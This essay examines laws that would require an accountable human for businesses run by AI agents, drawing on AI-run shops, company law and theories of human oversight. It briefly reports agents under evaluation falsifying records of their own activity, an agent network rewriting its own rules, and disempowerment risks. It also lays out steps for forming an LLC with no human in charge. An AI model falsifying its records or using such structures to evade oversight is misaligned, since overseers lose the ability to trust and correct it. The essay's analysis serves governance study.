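# Requiring an Accountable Human for Businesses Run by AI

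## AI-run businesses and the pressure of law on how firms are organised

An AI-run business is one in which AI agents make the everyday decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Such businesses already exist, though most are small and several began as experiments. In 2026 Argentina and the US state of Delaware drafted laws for companies that AI agents would manage. Laws can instead require a human to answer for every business that agents run. Whether that would keep people in charge depends partly on how agents run firms and partly on how organisations respond to laws that dictate their structure.

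An online wholesaler that sells cups, napkins and cleaning supplies to cafés might be run by four AI agents. One watches competitors and sets prices, another forecasts demand and orders stock, a third negotiates and signs contracts with suppliers, and a fourth pays invoices from the company's bank account. A separate logistics firm stores and ships the goods. The owner checks the bank balance once a month and could not explain why the price of napkins went up from one day to the next.

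The wholesaler is imaginary, but real businesses already have similar features. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona secured permits for outdoor seating, advertised jobs and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. In Andon's shops and cafés, a lead agent usually acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle procurement, logistics and messages to customers (Fortune, 2026).

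The same start-up signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Accounts differ on how far Luna runs the shop. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and takes problems it cannot solve to "the Board". A reporter for the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), thought humans had to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

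The shop's first dismissal shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Luna, the shop's AI manager, had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reassess the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab, which formally employs all the staff, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A law that requires a responsible human has to specify whether being in charge means writing the rule, noticing the problem, recommending the dismissal, or reviewing the recommendation and carrying it out.

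### Who answers when an agent acts

In law, a natural person is a human being, and a legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, including a company. The wholesaler's company is a legal person but its agents are not, so when the contracts agent agrees to buy 400 cases of cups, the company is the buyer. The company is the agent's principal, the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts.

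Limited liability means that owners normally lose only what they invested when a company cannot pay. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting of the Delaware proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that this kind of liability shield would be the incentive to take part. Suppose the purchasing agent orders ten times more cups than the wholesaler can afford. The supplier can sue the company, but if the company's account is empty, the owner normally owes nothing more, as with any failed company. In an ordinary firm, though, the supplier could at least find the employee who placed the order and ask what had happened.

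Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap" in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that some system authorised it to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Blycha and colleagues advocate their own registration architecture, which gives them some reason to overstate the gap, and courts can already deal with simple cases. They cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Cases are harder when agents from several companies deal with one another, or when the company that should be held responsible has neither money nor staff.

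Responsibility can also lapse within a single business. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced in November 2026 that a network of agents called Steve was running three small online businesses it had bought, while a human owner set direction and approved the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how two of the agents passed a website update back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disagreements. This was probably a sensible fix, but it gave the missing responsibility to more software.

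### The worry about firms that need no people

The safety worry is that firms which need no people could gradually stop serving human interests, and that competition could favour them anyway. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and boycott products, but more because these systems have always depended on human labour and thought. Consumers, for example, can buy what they want mainly because firms need their labour and pay them wages. If AI does the work instead, that dependence weakens, and deliberate action also becomes less effective, since a strike has little force against a firm with no workers.

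Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose to firms that hand over control, because AI systems will come to make faster and better decisions about investment and supply. This could happen without any agent plotting against anyone. A rival wholesaler whose human buyer reads every contract might answer a café's enquiry the next morning, whereas the agent-run wholesaler would answer in seconds and pay no buyer. Existing law adds to the imbalance, because employing people brings minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while running agents brings few equivalent costs.

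One weakness in the argument is that human oversight is a handicap only where it costs more than the mistakes it catches, and so far the mistakes have been expensive. Andon Market had only $60,000 of its $100,000 left by September 2026. Skyfall reported that one of its three businesses had more than doubled its monthly revenue and another was about 3 per cent below its level at purchase; the third was too new to judge. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress will continue without interruption while human power declines.

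Neither point removes the worry. The objection about uninterrupted progress applies mostly to the final stage, in which humanity as a whole loses control. Pressure on individual firms can begin as soon as agents become cheaper and more reliable than managers in some trades, and online wholesaling looks like an early candidate. The losses may also be temporary. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the AI company's San Francisco office that lost money under an early version of its Claude model. Newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely eliminated the loss-making weeks within months. Some companies also want to remove the human. *Andon Labs*, the start-up's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, gives the aim as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In September 2026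 Andon Labs offered the platform behind its shops to other businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list.

### What law does to the shape of organisations

If competition drives people out of firms, a legislature might require firms to bring them back. Sociologists have studied this sort of pressure for decades to explain why organisations in the same line of work are so alike. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave the best-known answer in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000). They argued that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive marketplace as the main force behind bureaucracy. They called the process of growing alike isomorphism and distinguished three forms of it.

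Coercive isomorphism occurs when organisations grow alike because the law or others they depend on require it. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who do not know what works copy firms that seem to be doing well. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in training and carry them from one employer to the next. The wholesaler could meet all three. A statute might require it to appoint a responsible director, rivals might copy its agents, and its outside accountants might expect the same monthly reports from it as from every other client.

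Coercion in this sense includes more than legal requirements. DiMaggio and Powell had watched consultants at work in WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut the government funding it relied on. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes how the station was under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. A bank that refused to open an account for the wholesaler until it named a human director would be applying the same kind of pressure, even if no statute required it. Imitation probably now leads AI-run businesses to keep fewer people, so a legal duty to keep one would have to counteract that tendency.

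*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) separates an organisation's formal structure, such as its offices, titles and procedures, from its day-to-day work, and argues that much of this structure exists because outsiders expect it. Some of these expectations come from legal mandates and licences. For example, a firm that puts up No Smoking signs protects itself against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. The required structure gives the firm legitimacy, which brings it loans, customers and official tolerance, whatever the structure's effect on the work.

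Required structures often get in the way of the work, and organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means they adopt the structure on paper but work as before. In Meyer and Rowan's account, managers delegate activities without looking closely at them, goals become vague, and inspection becomes a ritual. Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value, because checking is costly and might reveal problems they would have to act on.

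Suppose the wholesaler has to name a director who oversees its agents. The owner names a cousin, who signs a statement every quarter that the agents' decisions were properly reviewed. The registrar receives a complete form, and the agents keep buying cups as before. This is ceremonial accountability, in which the person a business names as responsible does not direct it. Competition of the kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe gives the owner a reason to do this, since real review would slow the wholesaler down.

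Meyer and Rowan denied that ceremony is fraudulent, and observed that people who commit themselves to a façade often work hard behind it to make things turn out well. A school may ignore half its own rules and still have teachers who care whether the children learn. This is less reassuring when a business has no people working behind the façade. Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as with schools and hospitals. A café can easily check whether its cups arrived, so the wholesaler's deliveries should stay tightly managed, but the café cannot tell whether a human directed the wholesaler. The paper is theoretical, and its propositions and illustrations do not show how often decoupling happens or what prevents it.

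In a small test at Anthropic's office shop, a required procedure helped more than an added supervisor. In the second phase, the company put an AI chief executive over the AI agent that kept the shop and required it to approve all financial decisions. Anthropic found that the chief executive granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It helped more to make the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots, so a human in the post might have done better. When both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a member of staff told them that a US law of 1958 forbids such contracts,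 and the chief executive cancelled the plan. But that person knew the law and happened to be watching. A human who approves hundreds of requests a day without reading them would do little better than the AI chief executive did.

Legislators who want a human in charge have three main devices. They can require a named responsible person, a human whom the business must identify as answerable for what it does. They can require a registered identity for each agent, an official, checkable record that ties it to a person or company. Or they can require a licence, which the business must obtain before trading and which an authority can suspend or withdraw. Each device deliberately applies coercive pressure, but the wholesaler could satisfy any of them by filing the right document, which may or may not lead its owner to begin directing the agents.

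## Whether a company can already operate with nobody in charge

All three devices would add to company law that, in parts of the United States, may already allow a business to run with no human in charge. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a story that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986 about Personless Corporation, a widget maker. The company buys back its shares, dismisses its employees and hands management to computers, but still enforces its contracts and supports political candidates. Dan-Cohen argued that the change made little difference to the company's legal status. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that anyone can set up a very similar company under existing law.

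### Forming a company with no members

Bayern's construction uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form with very flexible rules on management. The owners of an LLC are its members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, determines how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, first proposed a memberless LLC as a legal shell for software that could hold digital money on its own account, such as a program managing a network of vending machines. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps, which the owner of the cup wholesaler could follow like this:

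1. The owner forms an LLC, files the paperwork with the state and becomes its only member.
2. The owner has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the four agents decide.
3. The owner transfers the agents' hardware and any rights in their software to the LLC.
4. The owner withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The company is still the only legal person, but its operating agreement now gives legal effect to the agents' output, much as an ordinary agreement can commit a firm to pay its owners an amount set by a formula. The LLC can own the stock of cups and sue a café that does not pay. It must also obey the law, and the state can dissolve it. If a supplier sued and nobody answered, the supplier would win by default, so Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company. The software can be as simple as one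 of Bayern's examples, an escrow program that holds money until both sides of a deal have done their part.

The dispute is mostly about the fourth step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, because it is not on the act's list of dissolution rules that cannot be changed. New York's statute is more explicit. As Bayern (2019) notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, it gives a memberless LLC 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

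A variant avoids the memberless company. The owner forms two LLCs, gives each an operating agreement that defers to the agents, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each LLC now has one member, as the statutes provide for, and no human owns either. In an ordinary corporation, Delaware law bars the voting of shares held in this sort of circle, because the existing board could otherwise use them to keep itself in control. LLC statutes typically contain no such bar.

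Bayern also describes a way to give an LLC human members but leave them powerless. An organiser could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to join, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 members in advance to vote no. Four people who liked the project could get the same result more cheaply by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

### Whether the courts would accept it

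Matthew Scherer criticised the fourth step in a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer argues that an LLC stops being an LLC once it has no members. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Scherer reads the uniform act as recognising only companies run by members or managers. Scherer also expects courts to reject a memberless LLC as an absurd result, even if the literal wording permits one.

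Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute expressly covers LLCs that have no members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, even one with no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Dissolution begins a winding-up that can take years. The company still exists during that time, and a program could in principle conduct the winding-up.

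Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about definitions. The Virginia example proves less, because lawyers keep these "shelf" companies ready for clients who need one. A legislature that lets a company wait for members has not necessarily agreed to let it operate permanently without them. German lawyers have debated the same question since 1915. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) reports the prevailing German opinion that a company can survive the loss of its last member, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. An American court could adopt the same rule.

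Even so, a court that disliked memberless companies might struggle to do anything about them. Bayern imagines an LLC controlled by a robot that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and object. It is hard to say what wrong they could sue over, or what the court should do with the house. Similarly, the wholesaler might have filled thousands of orders for cups before anyone challenged it. But both examples assume that the company pays its debts. A supplier with a large unpaid invoice would certainly have a claim, and a judge deciding who should pay it might look more closely at the owner who walked away.

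The two-company variant has a stronger legal basis, since even Lynn LoPucki, who thinks such companies should never exist, accepts it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls Bayern's claim about memberless LLCs questionable under both the New York and the uniform statutes, but concludes that two LLCs owning each other would satisfy them. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern allowed that everything in law is open to dispute, but maintained that the structures "already work today".

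The two also disagree about whether removing the last human matters. Bayern points out that a program needs only one willing person to authorise it, so an owner who keeps the formal power to intervene but never uses it produces much the same business as one with no human in charge. LoPucki replies that an owner can still be deterred. The police can threaten the owner with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure, even if the owner has not looked at a purchase order in a year. LoPucki is persuasive on this point, because the wholesaler's owner directs very little but could still be prosecuted.

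### Rules that already demand a human

Corporations, the form that most large American businesses take, face stricter rules than LLCs. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that a corporation's managers must be natural persons, while a legal person may manage other kinds of firms. Delaware, for example, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. The law professor Zhaoyi Li has proposed giving AI systems a minority of board seats. In a review of the proposal, *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, Heminway (2026) notes that legislatures would first have to abandon requirements like Delaware's.

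LoPucki found a way around Delaware's rule without putting software on the board. The statute requires a board to manage each corporation unless the corporation's certificate says otherwise, so LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead. Other scholars had already read the statute this way. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter, but a filing office's acceptance of a document is weak evidence that a judge would uphold it.

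In the United Kingdom, at least one director of every company must be a natural person. LoPucki observes that two corporate directors could outvote the human. Parliament legislated in 2015 to ban corporate directors, but the ban was not yet in force when Bayern and colleagues wrote two years later. They suggest using a limited liability partnership, a British form that needs two members but no board. Two companies could form one and agree to treat a program's acts as the partnership's own. If the two were British companies, each would still need a human director. The arrangement could do without people only if the members came from somewhere with laxer rules.

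Bayern and colleagues also consider having both members leave at the same time. The law makes a member personally liable for carrying on alone for more than six months, but no member would remain to be held liable. They doubt the arrangement would last, since a creditor could ask a court to wind up the partnership. Nobody could sign its accounts either, and the registrar could eventually strike it off.

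LoPucki also examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States, choosing the common type of business in each that was most open to control by software. The results reflect the law as of 2018 and are ordered from most to least receptive.

| Jurisdiction and form | May companies own each other in a circle? | Humans the law requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | Weak prohibition | None |
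| UK company | No | One director |
| Chinese LLC | Yes | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | Yes | One director |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | One representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | No | One managing director |

None of the eight allowed a company with no members, though in all of them the members could be other companies. The duties attached to the posts that a human must hold vary greatly. India's designated partners are responsible for filings and liable for penalties, and have no other duties under the statute. Swiss managing directors have a duty of overall management that they cannot transfer. LoPucki concludes that, outside Switzerland and China, the requirements seem designed to ensure that somebody can be held accountable, without giving that person independent control. The owners can usually replace the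 person at will, and professional nominees accept such posts for a fee.

Bayern and colleagues describe still tighter control of Swiss foundations. A foundation has no members by definition, so it suits a program meant to outlive its founder, such as one that maintains a permanent digital archive. But the Swiss government expects at least three human trustees, the foundation must have a permissible purpose, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Someone who wanted to set up a business without human direction would probably do so elsewhere.

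### Laws written with software in mind

Some legislatures have instead adapted company law to businesses that run on code. These laws usually cover decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that pool digital assets and make decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. In Wyoming, a DAO can be an LLC if its founding articles identify it as a DAO, and a 2024 act also lets DAOs operate as nonprofit associations. Vermont has a type of LLC whose governance can run "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. In the Marshall Islands, a 2022 act lets DAOs register as LLCs.

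These laws are mostly written for groups of people who vote, but they may also allow software to take part. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how the school's legal clinic explored whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold its own membership interest. In many DAOs, whoever holds the organisation's digital tokens can vote, and *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* raises the question of what would happen if software held most of the votes and elected another program as administrator.

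Other legislatures have tried to deny AI legal personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines two such laws. Idaho's, passed in 2022, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah's, passed in 2024, forbids public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would have gone further by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that legislators in several states had moved to prohibit AI personhood by June 2026. English law does not recognise AI as a legal person either, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins found no proposal before Parliament to change that.

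An ordinary company managed by software may fall outside all of these laws. Idaho's law would not affect the wholesaler, because the LLC, not its agents, holds the legal rights. The LLC owns the cups and signs the contracts, and no state proposes to stop LLCs from being legal persons. A ban on AI holding office comes closer to addressing the problem, but the wholesaler could appoint a second LLC as its manager and describe the agents as tools that the second company uses. To apply the ban anyway, a court would have to determine who actually makes the decisions, regardless of title. Bayern doubts that anyone can draw a workable line between an autonomous business and a nearly autonomous one, because many ordinary firms already follow procedures that no single person controls.

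### How much one willing jurisdiction matters

Bayern and LoPucki agree that a single willing state might be enough to let a company operate with nobody in charge. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed governs relations among the company, its owners and its managers, wherever it trades. A wholesaler formed in Wyoming could therefore sell cups in Ohio while following Wyoming's rules on who may run it.

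LoPucki also argues that competition for registration fees gives governments a reason to regulate companies less. Some governments depend heavily on these fees. Delaware drew more than a quarter of its revenue from them in 2005. A company can incorporate almost anywhere, regardless of where it does business. If one government tightens its rules, the company can form an identical company in another jurisdiction, transfer its assets on paper and dissolve itself, without moving any physical goods. LoPucki expects this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all" and considers it virtually impossible for any one government to keep software from controlling companies.

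The Delaware and Argentine drafts of 2026 support part of this, and Delaware is the kind of seller LoPucki had in mind. But LoPucki's own comparison fits the theory less well. LoPucki classes Switzerland as a corporate haven that sells companies mainly for use abroad, yet Switzerland has the strictest rules of the eight. Havens evidently compete on more than laxity, perhaps because a reputation for order also attracts business. Voters may matter too, since a legislature that earns little from company fees has less reason to ignore them. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered US voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control.

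Other governments also have some power over a foreign company. According to LoPucki, a US state may exclude companies formed elsewhere or set conditions on their business there, as long as it does not improperly burden trade between states. It can also seize assets within its borders. In practice, most states only require a foreign company to identify itself, appoint a local agent to receive legal papers and pay a fee. California applies some of its own company law to businesses located mainly there, but LoPucki points out that those rules cover shareholders' meetings and the election of directors, which hardly matter to a software-controlled company.

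EU member states have less freedom to refuse companies formed elsewhere in the EU. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners had formed it there to avoid Danish capital requirements. A company formed in one permissive member state could therefore operate in the others. Brensing (2026), who favours a form of legal personhood for AI, reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development. Companies from outside the EU have no such right unless a treaty grants it, although LoPucki thinks a 1954 treaty probably gives American companies much the same position in Germany.

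A rule for companies that trade in a state would therefore be harder to escape than a rule for companies formed there. If Ohio required a human director only in companies formed in Ohio, the wholesaler could register in Wyoming and keep selling to Ohio cafés. Registering elsewhere would not exempt it from a rule that every wholesaler selling to those cafés must have a responsible human. Such a rule could still be challenged for burdening interstate trade, and courts would probably be more likely to uphold it if it treated local and outside firms alike. It would be hardest to enforce against a seller with no warehouse, bank account or staff in the state.

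The state would also have to find out who controls the company, and the United States has made this difficult. In 2018 most states asked for no ownership information when someone formed a company, so they had none to give the police. LoPucki reported that a federal disclosure bill had been pending for nine years and had little chance of passing, but in 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act. It required most small companies to report the individuals who owned at least a quarter of the company or exercised substantial control over it. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. The Treasury can revise that rule without Congress.

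After the exemption, only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state had to report their owners, and even they did not have to report owners who were US persons. A wholesaler formed in the Cayman Islands and registered in Ohio had to file a report, but one formed in Delaware did not, even if it and another LLC owned each other and no human owned either. Restoring the reporting duty would at least force such a company to name someone or break the law, but it would not show whether that person had ever overruled the AI agents.

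## What makes a person accountable and not merely named

A name on file lets outsiders find someone, but it doesn't make that person accountable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This assumes that actors answer for their own conduct. At the cup wholesaler, agents make the decisions, so whoever answers for them must also know what the agents are doing and be able to change it.

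Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat knowledge and power as separate requirements. They argue that a human overseer reduces risk only with causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A legislature can hardly write self-control or good intentions into a form. Adding knowledge and power to Bovens's definition gives five conditions:

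1. Identification: outsiders can find out who the person is and where to reach them.
2. Explanation: a court or regulator can make the person explain what the business did.
3. Sanction: someone can punish the person or make them pay.
4. Knowledge: the person knows enough, or could readily find out enough, to judge what the agents are doing.
5. Power: the person can change or stop what the business does.

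### What a register can check

A registrar can check identity with a passport and proof of address. It is harder to check whether the person can explain what the business does and be sanctioned for it. The registrar can confirm that the person has accepted a legal duty to answer questions, lives where a court can summon them and holds insurance, but not whether their answers will be good or whether they will still have money when a supplier sues.

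The registrar can judge a person's knowledge and power only from documents. The wholesaler could file a training certificate and a board resolution authorising its director to stop the agents. Neither would show whether the director has opened the purchasing log this month or has the password to the control panel. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares delegation to AI agents with a power of attorney, which hands over control only in writing, to a named person and within limits, and which the giver can revoke. It argues that control handed to an agent today has none of these features. A register could require such a document, but the right to revoke control is of little use if nobody at the wholesaler knows how to revoke it.

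An inspector could learn more in half an hour by asking the director to explain last month's largest order and then to halt the purchasing agent on the spot. After something has gone wrong, the best evidence would come from records that the business kept at the time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of logs that record each decision and what the operator could see when approving it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that records cannot support a finding of liability unless they show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence that person had and when they could have stepped in. The agents must not be able to edit these logs. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation falsified records of their own activity.

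### Five people the wholesaler might name

The wholesaler could name any of five people as its responsible human. A passive investor put in $50,000 and receives an annual statement. A director meets the owner every quarter to review a summary of sales and costs. A legal representative signs tax returns and accepts court papers. An operator watches a dashboard and can halt all four agents. A supervisor reads the agents' larger purchases and contracts and flags the doubtful ones. The table shows how ordinary company and employment law would probably treat each of them.

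| Candidate | Identification | Explanation | Sanction | Knowledge | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive investor | Only where owners must register | Rarely | Normally loses the investment at most | No | Can vote or sell |
| Quarterly director | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only from summaries | Wide on paper, slow in practice |
| Legal representative | Yes | Yes, but has little to tell | Yes, if the law attaches penalties to the post | No | Can refuse to sign |
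| Operator | Known to the employer | As a witness | Mainly dismissal | Sees breakdowns, not bad bargains | Can stop the agents, not redirect them |
| Supervisor | Known to the employer | As a witness, in detail | Mainly dismissal | Yes, for the decisions they read | Only if the agents wait for approval |

None of the five meets every condition. The director and the legal representative are easy to find and punish, and company registers usually list them. The operator and the supervisor know more about what the agents are doing, but they are employees, and company registers would normally leave them out. If a law requires only a name, businesses are therefore likely to name the people who know least about what the agents are doing.

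The director comes closest to meeting all five conditions, and could do so by taking over the operator's controls and reading the supervisor's reports every week. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests attaching accountability to roles fixed in advance, such as a system's owner or an approval authority, so that no one has to identify a single decisive actor afterwards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would give every AI identity a human owner who is accountable "in substance, not merely form". Both proposals depend on the business giving the person in the role the access that goes with it.

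### What it takes to control an automated system

Philosophers have described in more detail the knowledge and power an accountable person needs. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes up a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments widely agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" but could not say what it meant. The paper argues that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome without controlling it. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

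Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The wholesaler's pricing agent might fail in a similar way. The owner is happy for it to charge more when demand rises, but would not want it to triple the price of cups for a café that is feeding people after a flood. If the agent triples the price anyway, it was following demand, which happened to match the owner's wishes in ordinary weeks.

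*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to approve each one. An agent's principal writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the events that require it to ask a human. The principal later inspects the pattern of the agent's actions and revises the instructions. This seems a realistic way for the wholesaler's director to gain power without reading every order. But the account does not cover systems in which several agents negotiate with one another, and the wholesaler's contracts agent may deal with suppliers' agents every day.

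Tracing requires at least one human, among those who design or use the system, who can understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The term comes from cases such as a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly. The driver is still responsible for the crash because responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving.

Meaningful human control is looser in one way than a law that requires a named responsible person. The human who understands the system could be an engineer at the firm that built the agents, so the wholesaler might meet the standard without a competent person of its own. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. The commander is culpable because the weapon is under human control. An owner who tells the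 agents to cheat suppliers would be culpable for the same reason.

### Taking the blame without the control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens when a person stays responsible for an automated system after much of the control over it has moved elsewhere. If the system fails, that person becomes a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

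In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room's readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but chose not to shut down the reactor.

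Air France Flight 447 is closer to the wholesaler case, because a rule had named the responsible person in advance. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news reports focused on the pilots. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even as computers took over most of the flying. A statute that names a company director could likewise keep the director responsible as AI agents take over more of the business.

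Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often the wrong person is blamed. The operators and pilots also made real mistakes. Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while the technician's screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already established the fault. Investigators of an AI-run business would likewise need time and good records to look beyond the nearest human.

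At the wholesaler, the nearest human is the supervisor. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a hospital nurse in the same position. A chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not take, and the nurse, who has become the human check on the chatbot, gets the blame for missing the error.

People who have no real choice seem to feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and an AI system let participants choose from all six, four, two or only one. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash, less knowledgeable and less causally connected to it than those with a choice. They did not hold the developer any more responsible.

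The experiment measured the feelings of people with little experience of drones, and nothing was really at stake. It is still relevant to how the wholesaler might design the supervisor's screen. Participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six, so a second button might be enough to make the supervisor feel in charge. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add false choices to create that feeling. Only the single-option group made better decisions than the others, which suggests that a business may sometimes have to choose between the most accurate decisions and giving a human real control.

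### People who meet only some of the conditions

The operator can halt the agents but lacks the information to judge when to do so. One night the purchasing agent orders 40,000 cups, about ten times the usual number. It may have made a mistake, or a music festival may have placed a large order. Halting the agents could lose a good customer, and letting them continue could ruin the company. The dashboard doesn't show which case it is, so the operator can be accountable for knowing how to halt the agents, but hardly for judging this order.

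An owner who could see the festival's order but never looks still has the relevant knowledge by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test, which is whether a person is "in the position to understand" the system. If owners had to have actually looked, anyone could escape accountability by not reading the logs.

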